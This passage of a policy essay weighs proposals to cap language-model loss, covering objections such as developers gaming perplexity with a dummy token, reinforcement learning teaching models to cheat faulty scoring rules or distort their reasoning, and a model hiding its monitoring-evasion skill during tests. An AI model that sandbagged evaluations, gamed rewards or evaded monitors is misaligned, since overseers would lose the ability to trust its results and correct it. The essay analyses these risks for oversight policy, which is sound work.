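His first objection is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower on Anthropic's capability index, so a falling limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

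Ivanov estimates that open-weight models at a fixed perplexity improve about 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The gap between their models and an unaided human overseer would then take about two years to grow as much as it now grows in one. Ivanov thinks halving the speed might still be worthwhile. But developers under a cap would have a strong incentive to put more effort into later training, so the remaining progress could be faster than he estimates.

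Kaplan also warns that developers could easily raise a model's measured loss without making the model weaker. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but might be capable of almost anything else. More subtly, a developer could make the model reserve 10 percent of its probability at every step for a meaningless token that never appears in the test. All its other probabilities would shrink to 0.9 times their value, and its loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A loss of 0.66 would become 0.765. The model would still rank real words in the same order, and the developer could remove the meaningless token before using the model.

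Even honest developers would need to agree on a unit for measuring loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are not hard. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most other measures, but that a limit on pretraining alone cannot be enough.

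Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap could push developers towards riskier methods. If they can't improve pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make a model behave in ways people didn't intend. A task with a faulty scoring rule can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Pachocki also supports this concern in his own essay, where he writes that a model which starts out well-intentioned can learn, under enough training on very hard goals, to distort its reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

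If better pretraining is what lets models solve hard problems without writing anything down, a cap on loss would keep them dependent on reasoning that overseers can read. These objections don't account for that advantage. Reinforcement learning might make the reasoning less honest, but overseers would still have some to examine. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

The two companies disagree less than they appear to in the exchange, since Pachocki, like Kaplan, wanted measurements besides loss. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the closest to what overseers need to know, but a model skilled at evasion would have a reason to hide that skill during a test, so it might score too low.

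Limits on finished models also let research continue. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objects that methods would keep improving while developers waited. If the computation needed to reach a given loss fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years at the limit developers would need only a ninth as much to reach it, and anyone who broke the agreement or stole the methods could immediately go far past the limit. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computation. But Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who prefers a limit based on perplexity, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

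### What the limits assume about ability

The case for a cap is weaker where returns to ability flatten, because systems above the cap could do little more than systems below it. The recent results in mathematics are strong evidence that returns have not flattened there, though they may well be flatter in long-range forecasting. Even where returns in useful work are flat, a cap may still be necessary, because overseeing a system that hides flaws is a contest that even a small advantage can decide. An AI system might be only slightly better than its overseers at planning a budget but much better at concealing a mistake in it.

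A cap also has to be set below the level at which a system becomes dangerous, and nobody can work out that level from the loss alone. A limit chosen in advance could come too late or block years of harmless progress. Tying the limit to monitoring helps, because developers would then stop when overseers could no longer keep up, whatever the loss. But the limit then depends on showing that monitoring works. Stein-Perlman thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon.

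Altman and Brockman want limits relative to people, but loss is a strange way to compare models with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans are worse at guessing the next token than even small language models. By that measure, AI surpassed people years before it could do most of their work. The comparison also depends on whether the people have AI assistants. An overseer with a team of them is more capable than one working alone, so human abilities could grow, and the limit loosen, simply because the assistants had improved. The overseer would then need to know whether the assistants were trustworthy, which is the same problem that chains of AI overseers face.

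Amodei's waiting period avoids the problem of measuring ability. Its effect depends on how quickly developers produce new models. A 14-day wait lengthens a six-month development cycle by about 8 percent, but it would double the cycle if AI eventually did the same work in two weeks. The rule would therefore slow progress most when progress was fastest. The capability gap would still grow, so the wait would be useful only if overseers could learn something important about a new model in two weeks.

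### Strong AI for defence

Slowing down is also dangerous. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defence. AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks little time is left to secure critical computer systems using the best available models. He also expects that people will need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents as they act and to invent protection against threats such as engineered pathogens.

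This argument assumes that returns to ability stay high in contests between attackers and defenders, so that most attacks would succeed if attackers had much better systems. A cap that only careful companies obeyed could then leave everyone else exposed. If every leading developer obeyed the cap, it would restrain attackers too, because few of them could train a model above the cap themselves, and the leading developers would have none to steal.

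The argument also works better for some kinds of defence than for others. When an AI system finds and repairs a security flaw, people can run the original attack again to see whether it still succeeds, and test whether the software still does its job. They can use a very capable system this way without trusting it much. Stopping a rogue agent in real time requires more trust, because the defending system would have to act before anyone could review its decisions, with enough access to shut down other systems. Pachocki himself warns against letting the need for defence become an excuse for recklessness. He thinks no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.
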